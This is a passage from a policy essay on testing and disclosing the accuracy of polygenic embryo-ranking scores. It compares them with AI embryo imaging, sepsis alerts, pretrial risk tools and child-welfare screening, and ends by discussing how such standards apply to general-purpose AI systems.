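An accurate statement may still mislead. A couple who read that A and B are tied may choose A anyway, because it comes first in the table. Most companies screen for at least a dozen diseases, and few people will carefully read that many pages like the specimen. Companies could also use a signed statement as a defence when a customer sues. Regulators should make companies test the statement on prospective parents and rewrite it until most can answer simple questions, such as how many children in 1,000 would be ill either way. There is little evidence on how well parents understand these reports. Genomic Prediction surveyed eight patients, and seven found their report easy to understand, but people can find a report easy and still misread it. If most parents still can't answer after several rewrites, the seller should give them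 a simpler product, such as a single group of embryos that are all reasonable choices.

Defenders of screening can also ask why polygenic scores should face these rules when other methods of choosing embryos don't. Clinics choose embryos by appearance without giving patients error ranges or results by ancestry. They also screen embryos for *BRCA* variants, though no trial has shown that this prevents cancer. Capalbo and colleagues answer that biologists know how *BRCA* variants cause cancer but usually don't know how the variants in a polygenic score affect disease. Clinics that choose by appearance learn within weeks whether a transfer has worked and can correct their methods after a few hundred patients, while clinics that rank embryos by heart-disease risk can't. The objection is still partly right, because clinics sold PGT-A for years before large trials. Patients would benefit if clinics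 also had to disclose how well appearance and PGT-A predict a birth.

Some people would oppose certain uses however good the data were. ASRM's objection to selecting for traits, for example, would apply even to a perfectly accurate IQ score. Greater accuracy might even worsen the pressure on parents that some people fear, since more couples would buy a score that worked. Those people also have reason to worry about the certification scheme itself, because officially certifying that an IQ score predicts differences between siblings would look like approval.

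Legislators, not the evaluator, should decide which uses to allow, and the evaluator should test whatever companies may legally sell. If it refused to test IQ scores while they remained on the market, it would avoid appearing to approve of them, but buyers would have to rely on the companies' advertisements.

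## How far do these standards carry over to other predictive models?

Other institutions also make serious decisions using weak predictions about individual people. Four of these uses are comparable to polygenic embryo screening: software that ranks IVF embryos from images, hospital alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), risk scores that judges see before a trial, and scores that help child-welfare agencies decide which families to investigate. Most of the proposed standards for testing and describing an embryo score suit all four. The more permissive standards, such as allowing the sale of a score however weak it is, depend on facts about embryos and would do harm elsewhere.

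### Six questions about five uses

| | Polygenic embryo ranking | Image-based embryo ranking | Sepsis alerts | Pretrial risk scores | Child-welfare screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone choose anyway? | Yes, one embryo of several | Yes, one embryo of several | Staff must decide whom to treat, with or without alerts | A judge must rule, but can release everyone | The agency must answer each report, but need not investigate |
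| Can they undo it? | Not after a birth | Not after a birth | Staff can stop treatment, but a missed case can be fatal | A judge can release someone later, but can't give back time in jail | The agency can close a case, but a separation or missed abuse does lasting harm |
| When does the outcome appear? | Mostly after decades | Within weeks for a pregnancy, nine months for a birth | Within hours or days | Within two years | Within two years |
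| Does anyone see the alternative? | No | Sometimes, if the first transfer fails | Not for the same patient | Not for people kept in jail | Not for children taken into care |
| Who bears an error? | The child and the parents | The patient | The patient | The defendant, or the victim of a crime | The child and the family |
| Did that person consent? | The parents did, but the child couldn't | Usually | Usually nobody asks | No | No |

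The first row has the largest consequences. Parents choosing one of five embryos need only the right ranking. Doctors, judges and caseworkers make a yes-or-no decision about each person, so they also need to know how large the risk is. If every predicted risk were twice too high, parents would still transfer the same embryo, but a judge who detained everyone above a predicted risk of 10% would jail people whose true risk was just over 5%.

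### Ranking embryos from images

Embryologists grade embryos by eye, and they often disagree. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo in 100 cases. All ten chose the same embryo in only half the cases. Several companies sell deep-learning software trained on images of past embryos and whether each led to a pregnancy. This software performs well on old records. Raz and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which models using images and clinical information predicted pregnancy with a median accuracy of 81.5%, against 51% for embryologists.

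A randomised trial by Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024), *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, had a less favourable result. It enrolled 1,066 women who had at least two embryos to choose from, at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. The researchers randomly assigned the women to have embryos selected using either a standard grading scheme or the recommendation of iDAScore, a program that scores time-lapse images. They wanted to show that the pregnancy rate with iDAScore was at most five percentage points lower. After the first transfer, 46.5% of the women in the iDAScore group were pregnant, compared with 48.2% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better, so the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than five points. Live birth rates were 39.8% with iDAScore and 43.5% with standard grading,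 a difference that could also be due to chance. Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore, employed some of the researchers.

The two methods picked the same embryo for 66% of the women in the iDAScore group, so any difference in pregnancies had to come from the other third. An overall gap of 1.7 points implies a gap of about 5 points among those women. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 7,800 patients to show that a true gap of 1.7 points lies within their five-point limit. A trial comparing two polygenic scores would also need many patients, because good scores often rank the same embryo first.

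Dirican adds that software can't change a patient's total chance of having a baby by reordering her transfers, since she eventually receives every viable embryo. This holds only if she continues until one succeeds or none are left. Some patients run out of money or hope after one failure, and for them the order matters a great deal. For everyone else, a better order saves time and avoids failed transfers. A polygenic ranking differs because its order determines which child is born, which is the purpose of the ranking.

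Clinics also get some feedback on image rankings that they will never get on polygenic rankings. If the top-ranked embryo fails and the next one becomes a baby, the clinic knows that the order was wrong for that patient. Over hundreds of patients, it can measure how often this happens.

Newer results are mixed. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, a 2026 study, tested a model and 20 embryologists on 1,681 pairs of embryos. The model picked the successful embryo 70.1% of the time and the embryologists 64.2–68.9%. In the clinics that counted live births, the figures were 67.6% and 60.4–67.4%, so the best embryologist nearly matched the model. Comparing pairs is a better test than measuring accuracy across all patients because clinics choose between embryos, but the study still used past records.

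Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* (July 2026) reports that AI did at least as well as traditional embryo selection in a small 2025 trial. It also describes a larger trial of time-lapse imaging, with nearly 1,600 participants in Britain and Hong Kong, in which 33.7% had a live birth with the imaging and 33% without. *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026), a trial that plans to enrol 520 participants, will test AI that uses both an embryo's appearance and the DNA it sheds into the culture fluid.

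*Time-lapse imaging and incubation*, from Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, gives automated embryo analysis a black rating, meaning that moderate or high-quality studies have so far shown no effect on the chance of having a baby. NICE's *Embryo selection guided by continuous time-lapse sequence as a treatment add-on* (2025), a draft review for the health service in England, relies on the same ratings. Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues (2025), in *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered*, question whether choosing among embryos helps patients at all.

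*AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) describes one group that charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool. The group's evidence comes from retrospective studies by its staff, which show only a marginal gain. In the randomised trial, iDAScore's clearest benefit was cutting the time to evaluate a patient's embryos from about 208 seconds to 21. Saving time is a good reason for a clinic to buy the software, but a poor reason to charge patients for it. Dutch clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras.

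### Sepsis alerts

Hundreds of American hospitals used a weak sepsis model for years, even though hospitals learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, which should make poor predictions easy to catch. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2017 and claimed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, about the same as a polygenic score for breast cancer among unrelated women. At the usual alert threshold, the model triggered alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

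Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and he considers them too imprecise for care. Both teams reported their figures honestly, but a hospital that bought the model because of the higher figure would have expected too much.

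A model's measured accuracy also depends on when its predictions are made. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study by Kamran and colleagues, who counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The Epic model still beat chance, but it was less accurate earlier in the stay. An alert is useful only if it arrives before a doctor has noticed the problem, so an accuracy figure that includes later alerts overstates the benefit. Similarly, including age and sex raised the published accuracy of heart-disease scores without helping parents choose between embryos.

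Accuracy also depends on the hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These are hospitals where a good alert could help most.

Epic no longer sells that version. After the Michigan test and critical press coverage, it advised hospitals to train a revised version on their own patients. This should improve the fit, but each hospital then has a different model, so a test at one hospital no longer shows how well the model works at another. At least two county emergency departments were still running the original version in 2023.

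Outside tests have since become more common. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a Duke Health model in another health system's emergency departments. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared a children's model's performance at two emergency departments with the vendor's own figures. Hospitals can run such tests with records they already hold, so they have little excuse for relying on a vendor's figures.

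### Scores for defendants and families

Judges in many American courts see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. A private company sells COMPAS, one of the best-known tools for this. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants to people recruited online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time, and the recruits' majority vote was right about 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which could use 137 pieces of information.

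A larger data set doesn't solve this problem if local conditions differ. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, built it from 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the score's cut-offs led judges to detain too many people. Embryo companies make the same mistake if they take the starting risk from the wrong country.

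Courts also can't observe what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by randomising what the judge sees. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment score, and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. A court that wants fewer missed hearings may do better to send reminders, which reduced them in another study.

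The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives call workers in a Pennsylvania county a score for each report of possible child abuse or neglect. In 2017 its developers reported that it was 77% accurate at predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and compared this accuracy to a mammogram's. They later found that their accuracy estimates were too high because information from the test cases had gotten into the training data, an error called data leakage. Embryo screening companies could make the same error if the data used to build their scores include relatives of the families used to test them.

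In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that if the county had followed the tool's score alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Call workers, who could overrule the score, reduced that gap to 9 points. In another study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a technical glitch had produced wrong scores for some families, who couldn't challenge them because they didn't know about the error.

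These results come from the tools' earlier years, and a county or court may have changed its model since. The debate has also shifted away from accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers design many of these systems to solve prediction problems, when what matters is how institutions then treat people.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

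The broadest criticism of such systems is *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023). They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. They concluded that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is. In the draft they called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the final version (2024), they wrote instead that the problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

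"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections and finds at least partial evidence for each in all eight of its cases. For COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, the evidence comes mostly from studies of those systems, but for a life-insurance score, all seven objections rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, such as studies of similar products. The paper also selects its cases partly by how much harm an error could do. Its survey therefore shows that these flaws are common in high-stakes systems, which is enough to justify asking developers for proof, but it doesn't show that every predictive system has them.

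Several of their objections apply fully to embryo ranking. One is that the outcome a model predicts often differs from what people care about. A court wants to know about crime but has data on arrests, and a company selling IQ predictions may be predicting scores on a 13-question reasoning test. Another is that the data come from a different population. Embryos may differ in ancestry from the adults in the data, and they will grow up decades later. They also argue that machine learning can't overcome the limits to predicting people's lives. Even a score that explains 16% of the variance in IQ puts two sibling embryos in the right order only 63% of the time.

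Wang, Kapoor and colleagues' central objection, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, largely doesn't apply to embryo ranking. They criticise work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compares some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. They say they found no real problem this simple. In courts, for example, setting a higher bail because of a high risk score can itself make reoffending more likely. But transferring an embryo doesn't change its genes, and the score predicts what parents want to compare, the outcomes if each embryo became a child. Embryo ranking is therefore closer to the umbrella problem than any of their eight cases. It isn't a perfect match, since parents who know a child's score may treat the child differently.

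Defendants scored with COMPAS say whether they agree with statements about stealing and violence, and a sensible defendant will give the answer that sounds law-abiding. An embryo also cannot manipulate its score, so only the sellers have a chance to cheat.

The objection about unequal errors takes a different form for pretrial risk scores than for embryo scores. Suppose a pretrial score labels people as high risk, meaning a 60% chance of re-arrest, or low risk, meaning 10%, and both figures are correct for every group. In a group where 40% are arrested again, 60% of people must have the high-risk label. In a group where 20% are arrested again, 20% must have it. Among people who are not arrested again, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second were labelled high risk. Unless the score predicts perfectly, no adjustment can remove this gap while the labels mean the same thing in both groups.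 Parents, by contrast, rank embryos within one family, so a score that is less accurate for some groups benefits them less but doesn't move harm from one group to another.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also accept that context matters. They set a higher standard for governments than for private firms, for decisions people can't avoid, and for systems that impose burdens rather than offer opportunities. Embryo ranking has a lighter burden of proof than a pretrial score on all these counts, because couples can buy it from several companies or not at all. But severe consequences increase that burden, and the child has no choice in the decision.

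One of the alternatives they recommend is a partial lottery, which picks at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Couples who don't use scores already do something similar, since they choose among suitable embryos without regard to later disease. A lottery is attractive for university applicants partly because each has a claim to a fair chance. Few people think embryos have such a claim, so the case for random choice is weaker when a score offers even a small gain. Clinics could still treat embryos with nearly equal scores as tied and let the doctor choose among them, since such small differences aren't a reliable basis for ranking.

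### Standards that transfer

Every evaluator should test a model on the comparison its users will make. For embryos this means comparing siblings, for sepsis it means testing on patients whose doctors don't yet suspect it, and for a pretrial score it means testing on defendants about whom judges are unsure. Dirican describes a study of 1,952 embryo transfers in which an automated image-based score predicted births less well once clinics had excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes. A clinic that uses PGT-A should therefore want accuracy figures for chromosomally normal embryos only.

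The standard of reporting accuracy by group also carries over, but the relevant groups differ. They are mainly ancestry groups for polygenic scores, but include cancer patients for sepsis alerts and counties with little violent crime for pretrial scores. Whenever users act on a cut-off, developers should report calibration for each group as well as AUROC.

Users also need absolute numbers, including the number of mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predicted mortality to decide who should have a hip or knee replacement. They calculated that reallocating surgery from the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year, nearly four for every operation avoided. A hospital manager can weigh those two numbers, as parents can weigh 50 cases in 1,000 against 27.

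Visible ties are harder to transfer because a judge can't declare a tie between release and detention. The equivalent is to label people whose risk the model can't place on either side of the cut-off. Kristian Lum and colleagues found that uncertainty in scores for missing a court date was large enough to put defendants with the same true risk in very different groups. A court could refuse to use the score for anyone whose plausible range of risk includes the cut-off, and decide those cases as it would have without a score. If that left few defendants with a usable score, the court would know that the tool can't reliably place most of them above or below the cut-off.

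### Standards that depend on embryos

Sibling tests are persuasive because parents pass on their genes at random, whereas doctors and caseworkers choose which patients to admit and which files to open. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated people with asthma as less likely to be readmitted because the hospital had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A doctor who trusted the model might have sent them home. Court and child-welfare records also contain the effects of earlier decisions, so developers of predictive models for those agencies need trials that randomly assign who gets the score.

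Such trials are practical in hospitals because the results arrive sooner. Long delays justify some allowances for embryo scores, such as accepting evidence from adults now in middle age and using percentile shifts as surrogate endpoints. Those allowances aren't justified for a sepsis model, because its vendor can count deaths, hours until treatment and false alarms within months. A hospital shouldn't accept a high AUROC in place of those results.

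Embryo scores also don't need a minimum accuracy, because even a weak score can help choose between otherwise similar embryos. That argument fails for pretrial scores, since releasing the defendant is always possible, and a barely accurate score could put someone in jail who would otherwise have gone home. The same is true of scores used to decide whether to investigate a family. Sepsis alerts are in between, because one extra alert does little harm, but nurses who get seven false alarms for each real case may start to ignore every alert.

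Disclosure works best when the person who reads it also bears the risk. A patient who pays for image ranking chooses for herself, so accurate numbers protect her fairly well. Parents choose for a child, and although they usually want what is good for the child, some may want height or IQ for their own reasons. A judge or county agency has even less reason to share the interests of the person being scored. Accurate disclosure about a pretrial tool helps the judge, but the defendant still needs to see the data, correct errors and appeal. The proposed rules for embryo scores include no such rights, since the child doesn't yet exist and can't correct anything later. Courts that adopted these rules would need to add those rights, which are the protection defendants need most.

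### Fixed scores and changing systems

There is a strong case against applying lessons from embryo scores to AI in general. A polygenic score is usually a fixed table of weights that gives the same number for the same DNA file and informs one kind of decision. An evaluator can freeze the version, test it on siblings and publish a result that stays true until the company changes the weights. People use a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, for medical questions, computer code and legal letters. Its answer depends on how they phrase the request, and the developer may replace the model within months. No single test covers all those uses, and a hospital would learn as little from an average accuracy across them as a couple learns from one accuracy figure for all ancestries.

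Trials struggle to keep up even with software much simpler than a chatbot. Illingworth and colleagues enrolled patients from January 2020 to September 2022 and published their results in August 2024. They also describe an earlier trial, registered in 2015, of an algorithm that assessed embryos on the third day. By the time the newer trial was published, most clinics routinely waited until the embryos were blastocysts. A four-year trial of a chatbot would probably report on a model that was no longer in use.

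General-purpose AI systems can also take actions. Parents and doctors decide what to do with a polygenic score over days or weeks, but an AI system that sends messages, changes records or orders tests can make a mistake and build on it before anyone checks. Telling the buyer the system's error rate does little to prevent this. The buyer would need limits on what the system may do, someone to monitor it, and a way to stop it. A disclosure statement for embryo screening doesn't have to cover any of these.

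These objections apply less to a general-purpose system that does one defined job. If a hospital asks a chatbot to flag patients with sepsis, the decision is the same as with Epic's model, and so is the test. The hospital can keep the version and instructions constant, run the chatbot on past patients using only the information available at the time, and count the missed cases and false alarms. The duty then depends on what the system is used for, much as the EU's AI Act attaches duties to a list of high-risk uses. When the developer updates the model, the hospital can repeat the test on last month's patients. A child-welfare agency would have a harder time, because it must wait two years to learn whether a new model's predictions were right and would have to rely on old records until then.
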